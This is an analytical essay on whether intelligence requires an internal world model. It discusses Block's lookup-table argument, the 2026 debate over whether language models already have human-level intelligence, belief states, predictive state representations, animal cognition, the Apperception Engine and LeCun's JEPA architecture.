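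Daniel Dennett suggested a more careful amendment to Block in 1978, that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. This is meant to exclude machines whose requirements multiply with every extra step, as the two-box table doubles in size with each extra reading. Block regards the amendment as a concession, because it places a condition, however small, on what goes on inside, and he also thinks it is hard to state correctly. People may not qualify if a system must avoid exponential growth altogether, because our brains may only postpone it for long enough. But if postponing it is sufficient, a table will qualify whenever the test is short enough.

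Choi's more recent definition is similar to Dennett's. It divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce by the length of a full description of the system. For the conversation table, the result is about 10^−400. A system "knows" a domain if its description stays the same length while the number of its outputs grows without limit. A circuit that adds numbers of a fixed width doesn't know addition, because wider numbers require more circuitry, but a short program for adding numbers of any length does. The definition excludes the table because of a fact about the system that no finite list of its answers would reveal. But it has an awkward consequence for the two-box task. Only two outputs are possible there, "left" and "right", so even the counter doesn't know the task, although it can handle any number of readings.

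A definition based on learning efficiency, such as Chollet's, rules the table out more directly, regardless of whether it contains a model. The table has every answer before the first question arrives, so it acquires no skill. But a transcript would not be enough to apply this definition. Block's list includes conversations in which the interrogator explains a newly invented card game and the other side makes a beginner's mistakes, asks about the rules and gradually improves. A machine reading from the list would appear to learn. A referee would have to know what the programmers had stored to find out that it had learned nothing, so the definition excludes the table only because it is not purely behavioural.

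Legg and Hutter's formula does not prevent a lookup table from scoring well. Rewards in their scheme are never negative and add up to at most 1 in any environment, and a finite number of environments carry almost all the weight. Nearly all of an agent's score therefore comes from a finite stretch of behaviour, and a large enough table that copied the agent over that stretch could get arbitrarily close to its score.

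Some philosophers have tried to keep the purely behavioural definition and reject Block's diagnosis. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not the processes behind it. If that is right, a good enough behavioural test would expose the machine. A tester could ask about this morning's news, for example, which the programmers could not have known when they wrote the list. Block replies that an intelligent castaway wouldn't know the news either. He also describes a robot whose table covers every possible series of sights and sounds, so it could respond sensibly to a newspaper. It is hard to see how that robot's behaviour could differ from an intelligent person's.

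The last possible reply is that behaviour is evidence of intelligence but not what intelligence consists in, much as a fever is evidence of an infection. Block agrees. He accepts that people normally judge intelligence by behaviour, but argues that behaviour can mislead. Anyone who takes this position can still use behaviour to test for intelligence, but no longer defines intelligence by it. The strength of the evidence then depends on what else could explain the behaviour.

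### The claim that language models already qualify

Chen, Belkin and colleagues answered yes to the title question of their comment article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026. The four work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science at the University of California San Diego. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.

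They measure machines against an individual person. As Erika Johnson explains in an article for the university, they require breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and more than superficial ability in each. They do not require perfection, mastery of everything, a human-like way of working or superhuman abilities. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, for which they cite GPT-4.5's results in the Turing test. The second, expert tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third, superhuman tier consists of revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make. They held that the leading language models of the time had already reached the first two tiers.

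The argument relies on treating machines and people alike. According to passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, we infer other people's intelligence from how they behave, talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and although no single test is decisive, the evidence adds up. On this reading, the quoted article uses behaviour as evidence of intelligence, and Block's table is no objection to that.

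The lookup table is an objection to the informal definition that Chen and his co-authors start from. They also can't exclude the table by appealing to efficient learning, because they reject efficiency as a measure of intelligence. Critics complain that language models need vastly more data than children do. Chen and his co-authors reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is just as good a player as one who took a year. That is true of chess skill, but a table of perfect chess moves would play at least as well as either master, so someone who thinks the table is unintelligent needs something besides skill to explain why.

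### Is answering "what if" questions enough for a world model?

Some critics say that language models lack an internal representation of the physical world. Chen and colleagues answer that having a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different, which they equate with answering counterfactual questions. One such question is whether a cup that broke on a tiled floor would have survived a fall onto carpet.

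The criterion places no condition on the inside of the system, although it sounds like the causal sense of "world model", the strongest of the three, because questions like this are about cause and effect. Block's list contains every hour-long conversation in which somebody asks about the cup and gets a sensible answer, so the list-searching machine has a world model by this criterion.

The two-box task shows how odd that is. Suppose someone asks what the sensor would probably have shown if the ball had been in the other box. The counter can't answer, because it can only open a box. Its makers could store the correct answer as one sentence, to be printed whenever that question came up. The system would then get this question right, though it would still keep track of the readings and find the ball in the same way as before.

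Li and colleagues use a very different definition, which requires a readable internal encoding of the present state but no answers to counterfactual questions. A system could satisfy either criterion and fail the other. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* takes a third view, that people's internal models enable them to answer counterfactual questions, explain what they see, predict what comes next and plan what to do. Treating the answers as a result of the model seems better, and it allows for a system that produces them by some other means. Ali Hasan, commenting on Daily Nous, adds that the criterion of answering counterfactual questions conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room argument, in which a man produces fluent Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding a word, and that the article does not address the conflict.

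The criterion is more convincing as advice about evidence. A long series of unforeseeable counterfactual questions is a hard test because no developer could have stored all the answers. Richens and colleagues go further for agents that pursue goals, proving that sufficiently general success requires a learned predictive model. Either argument would have to show that performance is connected to a model, whereas Chen and his co-authors make the connection true by definition.

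### What is known about how the answers were made

The philosopher Tim Maudlin used the lookup table as an objection to the article in a comment on the Daily Nous page, then discussed the evidence for intelligence. He agrees that we infer other people's intelligence from what they do, by inference to the best explanation, but says such an inference should use all the available information. When we judge a person, we know that the answers came from a human brain, and ideally that the person had no access to a phone. Maudlin compares this with judging at a glance that the fruit in a shop is real. A glance is normally enough, but not for a shopper who knows that many people have been making convincing imitations. We know that engineers built language models and that the models never grew up or went to school, so he thinks the inference that works for a person fails for a language model.

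The principle is sound, and it answers the charge of bias against machines. But it does not by itself show that the inference fails, because we know more about language models than that people built them. We know they are not Block's table, because a model that filled a thousand terabytes would contain fewer than 10^16 bits, far short of the 10^403 that Choi calculates for short conversations. Language models must therefore get their answers in a way that needs far less storage. A contributor to the discussion on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) cites research on how they do this, including studies of the circuits they use to pick up a new pattern from their input, but also cites evidence against systematic world models. By Maudlin's own rule, the inference should take both kinds of evidence into account.

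Maudlin is less cautious in a later exchange. When another commenter asks whether any output could be good enough to persuade him, he says that output alone never could, and he cites the lookup table as proof. That claim follows from Block's argument. He then says language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

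Chen and his co-authors answer parts of this objection. They say that people would credit intelligence to an alien who communicated only by radio, even though nobody could inspect its mechanism. Maudlin accepts that an alien would be a better candidate, but only because it would presumably have evolved much as we did. According to Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026), Chen and his co-authors also reject the charge that language models merely recombine their training data, because the models solve new, unpublished mathematical problems. That is good evidence against stored solutions, but weaker evidence about what the models use instead.

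Knowing how a system was made can also suggest where its performance will break down. On Leiter Reports, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter says that law professors find that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He attributes this to judges sometimes relying on political preferences or policy views that they leave out of their written opinions, and so out of the text the models are trained on. Another participant asks whether this shows a lack of intelligence or only a lack of information. The distinction matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the system contains, but it may not matter for a definition based on tasks, since the system fails either way.

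Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in Nature, denies that people and language models are comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how human minds work, and the concept of intelligence comes from them. But engineers designed language models and know their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of next-word prediction. Vannacci thinks this principle is enough to explain what the models do without mentioning intelligence. To establish artificial general intelligence, he says, someone would have to show that a system's known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

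No machine could meet that requirement, since every machine's behaviour has some mechanism that fully accounts for it. The same is presumably true of brains, and people would still be intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained how their brains work. Vannacci also conflates what engineers train a network to do with how the trained network does it. Engineers who trained a network to choose a box in the two-box task would know exactly what they had rewarded, but that would not tell them whether training had produced something like a counter or something like a table. Leon Bergen makes a similar point in Johnson's article when he says that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. The asymmetry is therefore smaller than Vannacci describes. People can inspect and alter a language model far more freely than a brain, but they have only begun to understand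 what they find.

P. D. Magnus, in *Turing cycles*, thinks the argument gets some details wrong, but his main objection is to the question. He calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities" and says the history of intelligence testing shows how easily people mistake such a collection for a single thing. His answer to the question in the article's title is therefore yes in one sense and no in another. He also objects that the article slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term associated with superintelligence and science-fiction robots, even though it distinguishes the two.

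Daniel Story raises a related problem in a comment on Daily Nous, which is that Chen and his co-authors define general intelligence by the cognitive tasks humans can do, but call it anthropocentric to insist on the ones that involve controlling a body. They accept that there is no sharp line, and say that clear cases are enough: humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not. But a language model is not a clear case, and on Magnus's view we would expect an uneven profile of abilities such as GPT-5's. Dividing intelligence into separate abilities still does not answer Block's question, because we can ask it again about each ability, as Choi does when he distinguishes a table of sums from a method of adding.

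## What does it take to represent something that cannot be observed?

The counter in the two-box task stores one whole number and has no part that resembles a ball or a box, but after twenty readings it nearly always identifies the box that holds the ball. Probability theory explains why one number is enough and exactly what a system needs to store about something it cannot observe.

### Updating a belief about the ball

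At the start, the ball is in the left box with probability 0.5. Suppose the first two readings are both "left". Two such readings have a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if the ball is on the left, and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if it is on the right. The boxes were equally likely beforehand, so the new probability of left is 0.64 as a share of the total:

0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.64 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 0.94

The pattern is easier to see in odds. A "left" reading is four times as likely when the ball is on the left (0.8 against 0.2), so it multiplies the odds on left by four. A "right" reading divides them by four. From even odds at the start, this gives:

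odds on left = 4^(left readings − right readings)

Two "left" readings give odds of 16 to 1, and so do seven "left" and five "right" readings in any order. An agent can forget the order and the totals and keep only the difference between the two counts without losing any information about where the ball is.

A belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states, given everything observed so far. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) divides an agent into a part that updates the belief state and a policy that uses it to choose an action. If the agent's knowledge of how its environment works is correct, it needs to keep only the belief state, because a complete record of its past would add no information about the current state.

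The general update also covers worlds that change:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ P(o | a, b)

Here b is the old belief state and b′ the new one. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of then observing o. The agent first works out how likely each state is after its action, then gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. In the two-box task the ball never moves, so only the reweighting and rescaling change the belief state.

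Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the full update with a corridor of four squares. The agent can recognise only square 3, the goal, because the other three look alike. Each time it tries to move east, it has a 90% chance of going east and a 10% chance of going west, and it stays where it is if the end of the corridor blocks the move. At first it is equally likely to be in square 1, 2 or 4. After one attempt without seeing the goal, the probabilities for those squares are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent has seen only identical squares, but it is now fairly confident that it is at the eastern end, because a move east from square 2 would probably have brought it to the goal.

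An agent needs a distribution, not just a best guess. If it remembered only "probably left", it could not tell whether one "right" reading should change its mind. The new reading should change its mind if the guess was based on one weaker reading, but not if it was based on ten readings of "left".

### Acting well without calculating probabilities

An agent that doesn't calculate a belief state can act as well as one that does. Kaelbling and colleagues show this with a riskier task similar to the two-box task, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a reward is behind the other. Opening the door with the reward earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also listen, which uses up 1 point and correctly indicates where the tiger is 85% of the time.

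With one action left, opening a door is better than listening only if the agent is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. One sound makes it 85% sure, and two sounds from the same side make it about 97% sure. If the agent can keep acting indefinitely, the best policy is to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is only 65% accurate, the difference has to be five.

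Kaelbling and colleagues turn this policy into a small graph. Each node represents a range of beliefs and has an action attached, and each sound moves the agent along an arrow to another node. The agent only needs to remember which node it is at. A designer can say what range of probabilities a node corresponds to, but the agent never uses those probabilities.

Similarly, the counter's number determines the odds, although the counter cannot calculate them. The counter keeps a belief state if that means carrying the same information as the odds, but neither the counter nor the graph keeps one if it means calculating with probabilities. The distinction also matters for trained networks, since researchers have read belief states from the internal activity of transformers, the kind of network behind most language models.

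### Predictions in place of hidden states

It is also possible to describe the state of the two-box task without mentioning a ball. Let q be the probability that the next reading is "left". After two "left" readings it is 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2, or about 0.76. That calculation uses the ball's position, but the following rules give the same result without it:

- after a "left" reading, q becomes 1 − 0.16 ÷ q;
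- after a "right" reading, q becomes 0.16 ÷ (1 − q).

The probability that the next two readings will be "right" and then "left" is 0.16. It is the same wherever the ball is, and anyone could estimate it by counting readings. Two "left" readings raise q from 0.5 to 0.68 and then to 0.76.

In *Predictive Representations of State* (2001), Littman, Sutton and Singh developed this idea for systems that also take actions. They define a test as a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction as the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. A predictive state representation is a set of such predictions from which the agent can work out the prediction for every other test. Unlike a belief state, which describes how things may be now, it describes only what the agent would observe if it took various actions.

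One example is a system with five positions in a row. "Float" moves it one place left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the right-hand end. The output is always 0, except that a reset produces a 1 if the system was already at the right-hand end. The chance of a reset producing a 1 is 1 immediately after another reset, 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, and it keeps falling towards 0.2 with more floats. Remembering a fixed number of past steps is not enough, because the last reset may have happened earlier. An agent with a belief state keeps five probabilities, one for each position. An agent that keeps predictions needs only two in principle, the chance of getting a 1 from a reset now and the chance of getting a 1 from a reset after one more float.

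"Predictive Representations of State" proves its main theorem for linear representations, in which every prediction is a weighted sum of the predictions the agent keeps. If a model with finitely many hidden states can describe an environment, a linear predictive representation can too, and the agent needs to keep no more predictions than the smallest such model has hidden states. The representation gives each possible history the same probability as the hidden-state model does, so hidden states are not needed to predict environments of this kind.

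The proof builds the tests from an existing hidden-state model, so it does not show that a system could find them from experience. Littman and colleagues hoped that predictions would be easier to learn than hidden states, because a learner can compare predictions with data, but they left this to future work. Sutton and Tanner (2004) continued working towards expressing knowledge of the world in "entirely predictive, grounded terms". However, in *Approximate Predictive State Representations*, Wolfe, James and Singh (2008) concluded that attempts to learn exact representations could not scale to complex systems, and began a theory of approximate ones.

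Predictive representations also complicate the search for world models. In the two-box task, the probability that the ball is on the left equals (q − 0.2) ÷ 0.6. A researcher could therefore use a simple probe to recover that probability from a system that kept only q, even though the rules for updating q contain no reference to a ball. The probe could not distinguish a system that predicts readings from one that tracks the ball.

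### What the hidden ball adds

The difference appears when the system gets a new kind of evidence about where the ball is. Suppose an engineer installs a second sensor and tells the system that the new sensor identifies the correct box 95% of the time, with errors independent of the old sensor's. The old sensor reads "left" twice, and then the new one reads "right".

A system that tracks the ball can use this reading immediately. The new sensor is 19 times as likely to read "right" when the ball is on the right as when it is on the left (0.95 against 0.05). The odds on left were 16 to 1, so they become 16 to 19, and the probability of left falls from 0.94 to 0.46. The system should now open the right box. If the old sensor had given three "left" readings, left would still be more likely, by 64 to 19.

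A lookup table of responses to the old sensor's readings has no row for the new sensor's reading, and nothing in it represents what the new sensor is 95% accurate about. A system that kept only q would have a similar problem. It could learn from experience, since the two sensors would agree 77% of the time, but it would need many readings to learn what the ball-tracking system could use after being told in one sentence.

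A defender of predictions can reasonably answer that tests can include actions, such as opening the left box and seeing a ball. After two "left" readings, the prediction for that test is 0.94, which is equivalent to the belief state. The engineer could then describe the new sensor as one that agrees 95% of the time with what opening the boxes would show, and a system that kept this prediction could also use the sensor immediately. On this view, the ball is a convenient name for a set of predictions. Someone who thinks the ball is more than that could reply that the set has no natural end. An X-ray machine, a set of scales and a friend who peeked would all add predictions to it, and all of these predictions depend on where the ball is.

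The counter carries as much information about the ball as the belief state does, but it can only add or subtract one, so it cannot calculate that the new reading should count for about 2.1 old ones. To use new evidence flexibly, a system needs a general method of combining evidence as well as a record that corresponds to the hidden fact.

### Do other animals reason about unobservable causes?

In psychology, transfer is the use of old learning in a new situation. Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli rely heavily on failures of transfer when they argue that only humans reason about things that cannot be observed. According to Penn (2011), other animals learn the perceptible relations that solve a particular task, such as bringing a tool into contact with food. He says only humans reason about unobservable mechanisms such as gravity and rigidity, which apply to tasks that may look nothing alike.

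Much of the evidence comes from trap problems. In a common version, food sits in a transparent tube with a hole in the floor, and the animal has to move the food without letting it fall in. Penn reports that apes find the task easier when they can pull the food instead of pushing it, or use a finger instead of a stick, and that rooks learn it much faster than chimpanzees do. He says that success did not transfer in any of these cases. An animal that understood why food falls into holes ought to do well with a different apparatus, but one that had only learned to move food away from a particular gap would have to learn the task again.

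These failures fit Penn's thesis but do not establish it. If apes do better with a finger than with a stick, handling the tool was part of their difficulty, and they might fail with a new apparatus for reasons unrelated to what they understand about falling.

Penn and Povinelli make a parallel argument about mental states. Suppose a chimpanzee leaves food alone after a dominant rival has faced it. The chimpanzee may understand that the rival saw the food, or it may only have learned that taking food a rival has faced leads to trouble. Its behaviour would be the same either way. An experiment can separate these explanations, much as the second sensor does, by introducing something for which the animal has no ready-made rule. Fumihiro Kano and colleagues did this with great apes in 2019, using a barrier that looked the same from a distance whether or not it was see-through. The apes first learned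 from their own experience whether they could see through their barrier. They then watched a person go behind a barrier that looked the same while somebody else took an object from its place. Apes that had learned the barrier was opaque tended to look towards the object's old place, as if they expected the person to search there. This counts against the strong claim about mental states, although where an ape looks is indirect evidence of what it thinks.

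Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, offer a broader explanation. Darwin held that human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind, but Penn et al. argue that there is a sharp break in how closely humans and other animals approximate a physical symbol system, which manipulates structured symbols according to rules. The break is in higher-order relations, which are relations between relations. An example would be seeing that a hole in one apparatus plays the same role as a ledge in another. Penn et al. call the inability to reason by such analogies the missing link.

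Bownds (2008), in *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds*, reports that the paper appeared with replies from other researchers, most of them opposed. Several pointed to flexible reasoning about relations in dolphins and birds. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, observed that nobody yet knew which early experiences lead to relational thought in people, and that animals might do better if given those experiences. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) attributes the apparent gap to the extinction of our closest relatives, whose abilities might have filled it, and calls it premature to trace everything to one trait. Wasserman's objection is the most damaging to the argument from transfer, because an animal's failure is weak evidence of what its species could learn if that animal had little relevant experience.

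Even if Penn is right, his standard requires much more than the two-box task does. The task involves tracking one hidden fact, the location of the ball, which the designers have already described. To meet Penn's standard, an animal would have to recognise kinds of cause for itself in unfamiliar settings.

### A program that invents hidden objects

Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of sensory input*, built the Apperception Engine, a program that comes up with hidden things on its own. Their view is close to an internal-model account because they take making sense of input to mean constructing a theory that explains it, and they regard successful prediction as "a sign, a surface manifestation" of having done so.

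The input is a sequence of simple facts, such as "sensor a is on", with some readings missing. A theory consists of a vocabulary of objects and properties, a list of facts that hold at the start, general rules, and constraints such as "every sensor is either on or off". Running the rules from the starting facts generates a complete history, which must contain every reading in the input. The theory must also satisfy four conditions of unity:

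- Spatial unity. A chain of relations connects every object to every other.
- Conceptual unity. Every property or relation appears in some constraint.
- Static unity. The facts that hold at any one moment satisfy all the constraints.
- Temporal unity. General causal rules connect each moment to the next.

The engine tries larger and larger vocabularies, which can include objects and properties that appear nowhere in the input. For each vocabulary, a logic solver looks for the smallest theory, measured by the number of starting facts plus the number of terms in the rules. When time runs out, the engine returns the smallest theory it has found.

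The engine sometimes needs hidden properties to explain what it observes. Its rules look back only one step. Suppose a sensor reads p, p, and then q forever. No one-step rule about p and q alone can explain this, because p is followed once by p and once by q, so something unobserved must distinguish the first moment from the second. If rules could look back two steps, the engine could use the rule that two p's in a row lead to q, and would need no hidden property here.

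Evans and colleagues tested the engine on five kinds of task, with a limit of four hours on a desktop computer. A task counted as solved only if the engine got every withheld reading right.

| Kind of task | What the engine had to do | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Cellular automata | Predict a ring of eleven on/off cells without being told which are neighbours | 249 of 256 |
| Rhythms and tunes | Predict how loud each drum or note will be | 22 of 30 |
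| Letter sequences | Continue sequences such as b, b, b, c, c, b, b, b, c, c | 23 of 30 |
| Binding | Combine readings from light and touch sensors on the same cells | 17 of 20 |
| Occlusion | Work out where moving objects are while others hide them | 18 of 20 |

The automata are the clearest success. The engine had to construct the relation between neighbouring cells before it could state a rule about neighbours. Evans and colleagues also claim human-level performance on the letter sequences, but the comparison is loose because the human results they cite come from 25 students who worked on a set called the Blackburn dozen, while the engine attempted thirty sequences.

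The engine easily beat two small neural networks, but each network learned from only one sequence of fewer than 300 bits and carried nothing over from other sequences. This is good evidence that the engine's built-in assumptions help when data are very scarce, but little evidence of how it would compare with networks already trained on a lot of other data.

*Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (Evans, 2020), a companion paper, says that performance deteriorates noticeably when any of the unity conditions is removed. The published figures support this for conceptual unity, without which the engine solves fewer than 7% of tasks in each of the three kinds tested. The reason is partly technical. Facts in the engine's language persist until an incompatible fact replaces them, so without constraints anything that becomes true stays true. Removing spatial unity makes much less difference. The engine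 solves four fewer automata, one fewer letter sequence and just as many rhythms and tunes. Temporal unity holds automatically, so it could not be removed.

The unity conditions do not exclude a lookup table either. Evans and colleagues prove that every input has at least one theory that satisfies the conditions, and they do so by inventing a separate hidden property for every sensor at every moment. The resulting theory is a lookup table written as rules. They call it degenerate and unilluminating, but it meets their definition of making sense of the input. The engine avoids it only because it is designed to favor shorter theories.

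The engine's other limits are practical. Somebody has to turn raw sensor data into simple facts first, the engine takes no actions of its own, and the search grows very quickly with the number of variables in the rules. The original version also tries to explain every reading, including mistakes. In the two-box task, where one reading in five is wrong, it would add hidden causes to account for the errors. A later version allows mismatches but penalizes them. It is still 88% accurate on simple sequences when 30% of the entries are wrong, although it needs sequences of about 30 steps where the original needed 10. Even this version returns only one best theory, so it might conclude that the ball is on the left without giving a probability.

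### Different hidden structures, same observations

For each of the seven automata the engine got wrong, it found a theory that fitted every reading it received and satisfied the unity conditions but predicted the next step incorrectly. More readings would have exposed those mistakes, though in other cases no further readings from the same sensors would help.

Evans and colleagues give an example with two sensors, a and b. Each repeats a cycle of two steps on and one step off, with b one step behind a. They describe three theories that explain this:

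- Each sensor is a separate machine that passes through three hidden states. This costs 16.
- The sensors are two cells in a ring of three, the third is invisible, and each cell copies its neighbour. This costs 12.
- The sensors move through three hidden cells, two black and one white, and are on when they are in a black one. This costs 17.

All three predict the same readings forever. The engine selects the ring because it is the simplest, but Evans and colleagues mention other ways to measure simplicity. If the sensors were really separate machines, the engine's theory would include a third cell that did not exist, and no failed prediction would ever reveal the mistake.

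An intervention could separate the theories. If sensor a is forced on when it would have been off, sensor b copies the change one step later if the sensors form a ring, but is unaffected if they are separate machines or move through coloured cells. In the coloured-cell case, though, repainting a cell would affect both sensors as they passed through it. The theories predict equally well what happens when nobody interferes, so choosing between them takes the kind of evidence that supports a causal model.

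The two-box task has the same problem in a simpler form. Suppose the system doesn't know how accurate the sensor is. A run of mostly "left" readings fits a ball on the left and a sensor that is correct 80% of the time, but it fits a ball on the right and a sensor that is wrong 80% of the time equally well. From readings alone, the system could learn that there are two hidden possibilities and track the odds between them perfectly, but it would have to open a box to find out which possibility went with which box.

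## Is an internal model a condition of intelligence?

Everyone in this dispute agrees that keeping track of a hidden ball does not make a system intelligent. They disagree about whether anything could be intelligent without an internal model of its surroundings. O'Reilly's *In search of a model for modeling intelligence* separates three possible answers. A rich model may be necessary for intelligence, it may be only very helpful, in which case most intelligent systems will turn out to have one, or it may be one of several ways to achieve intelligence. Only the first answer justifies including a model in the definition, and many of the best-known arguments for models show only that they help.

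### Trying out an action before taking it

The Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik gave the classic statement of the idea in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). In his account, an organism reasons in three steps. It translates outside events into an internal code, works out further states of that code, and translates the results back into actions or into expectations it can check. An engineer does much the same on paper when designing a bridge. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions can use it to try out several actions, choose the best and prepare for dangers before they arrive.

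Craik used "model" to mean a physical system whose parts are related in the same way as those of the process it imitates. The model doesn't have to look like that process. One of his examples, Kelvin's tide predictor, is a machine of wheels and pulleys that adds up the regular influences on the sea level. It goes through the same pattern as the tide, but faster, so its user can read off next month's high water. The counter in the two-box task shares some structure with the odds on the ball's position, but it can't represent what would happen if a box were opened. It has at most a state representation, whereas Craik's organism needs a predictive model.

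Craik argues that an organism that rehearses its actions internally takes fewer risks than one that has to learn everything from accidents. That advantage would explain why evolution favours models, but it does not show that an organism without a model would be unintelligent. People who argue for the stronger conclusion that every good controller must contain a model usually cite Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970.

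### Learning a new game

Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman contrast two ways of learning in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). In pattern recognition, a system sees many examples and learns which features of the input go with which output. In model building, it constructs an account of what causes its observations and can use that account to explain, imagine and plan.

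Their example is the Atari game Frostbite. The player jumps between moving ice floes, and each fresh floe adds a block to an igloo. Fish are worth extra points, and the player has to avoid animals and enter the finished igloo before the time runs out. DeepMind had trained a network called DQN to estimate, from the pixels on the screen, how much each joystick move was worth. DQN practised for the equivalent of 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional games tester who had practised for about two hours. Later versions came close to the tester's score, but they needed just as much practice as the original DQN.

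Lake and his co-authors also suggest changing the goal. Somebody who has learned Frostbite can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, beat a friend by only a few points, or touch every floe exactly once. DQN would have to train again for each of these goals because it learned how valuable each move is for one goal without learning what the move does. A system with a predictive model keeps its knowledge of the game separate from the goal, so it can use the same knowledge to pursue a new goal.

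This argument has held up better than the one about practice time. In *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), Max Schwarzer and colleagues describe an agent that, after two hours of play, slightly exceeded the human reference score on average across 26 Atari games. It chooses its moves without planning, so it is usually classified as model-free. But its training also required the network to predict its own later internal states, which is at least a step towards a model. Learning speed is therefore weaker evidence of what a system has learned than Lake and his co-authors hoped, but the test with changed goals still applies. They also limit their claim to machines that learn and think like people, so it does not exclude other kinds of intelligence.

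Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul make a similar distinction for language models in *From task structures to world models* (2024). They accept that these models have instrumental knowledge, which they define by a set of abilities. Worldly knowledge, the ordinary human kind, involves structured models of what exists and what causes what. For example, a language model that gives correct directions from a station to a museum has instrumental knowledge because it can do the task. It also has worldly knowledge to the extent that the directions come from something like a map, which would also provide the way back or a detour around a closed bridge.

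Yildirim and Paul treat having a world model as a matter of degree. They expect a system trained on tasks to recover as much of a world model as those tasks make worthwhile, given the resources it requires. On their view, one kind of knowledge requires a world model, and a language model might partly meet that requirement.

### A machine built around a model

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, turned Craik's idea into a design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). It has six modules:

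- Perception estimates the current state of the world from the sensors.
- The world model fills in what perception has missed and predicts the states that would follow from a proposed series of actions.
- The cost module gives each state a number for how undesirable it is. Designers fix one part of it, and another part, the critic, learns to predict future costs.
- The actor proposes series of actions and searches for the one with the lowest predicted cost.
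- Short-term memory holds past, present and predicted states, along with their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the current task.

The agent can also act without planning. Once it has found good actions by searching, it can train a separate policy to produce them directly, much as a practised driver changes gear without thinking about it. An agent trained this way may go for long periods without using its model, so an internal-model account should presumably require only that the agent can use the model when a skill fails.

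LeCun wants the world model to predict an internal description of a scene rather than its pixels. This design is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun, 2025), which cites Craik in its opening paragraph, describes the largest test of it. A JEPA's description can leave out details that nobody could predict, whereas a system that generates video, as the paper points out, has to predict the precise position of every blade of grass in a field.

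Training works as follows. The developers hide patches of a video, and a network called the encoder turns the visible part into lists of numbers. A second network, the predictor, guesses the numbers for the hidden patches. Another copy of the encoder calculates the target numbers from the complete video, and training reduces the difference:

error = ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here x is the video with patches missing, y is the complete video, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and Δ marks the positions of the missing patches. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. An encoder that produced the same numbers for every video would make prediction trivial. To prevent this, the target encoder Ē is a slowly changing average of past versions of E, and training does not adjust it directly.

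Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video. At this stage, they note, its predictions do not directly account for the effects of an agent's actions. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video and records of the arm's movements. This version, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the encoder's representation of the next frame from the frames so far and an action. The encoder alone provides a representation of the state, and adding the new predictor makes it part of a predictive model.

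To make the arm do something, an operator supplies a photograph of the desired result. The system looks for the series of actions a₁ … a_T that minimises

‖P(a₁ … a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

where s is the arm's position, z describes the current image and z_goal describes the photograph. It samples many series at random, keeps the ones whose predicted results are closest to the goal, samples again near those, and repeats this several times. Then it carries out only the first action, looks at the new image and starts again.

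LeCun told Newsweek that such systems are controllable because, by construction, they can only accomplish the goals they are given, according to VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*. This claim is too strong, because the search finds actions that the model predicts will reach the goal. The result therefore also depends on how accurate the model is and how well the cost function expresses what the operator wants.

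Leaving out unpredictable details risks losing ones that matter. Before the first reading in the two-box task, nobody can predict where the ball will appear, so a system that learned only from how predictable things are might leave out the ball's position along with irrelevant details such as a blade of grass. LeCun's 2022 design gives the predictor an extra variable to allow for several possible futures, but the predictor in V-JEPA 2-AC returns a single description. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review, mentions a version that represents uncertainty about the future, though its developers have tested it only in theory and on toy problems. Without some way to represent that uncertainty, a JEPA has no obvious place for a belief state.

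### One model for perception and action

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, starts from belief states. An agent has a generative model of how hidden states produce observations and how actions change those states. In perception, the agent works backwards from observations to hidden states, adjusting its beliefs until they account for what it observes. In the two-box task, this gives the same probabilities as the ordinary calculation.

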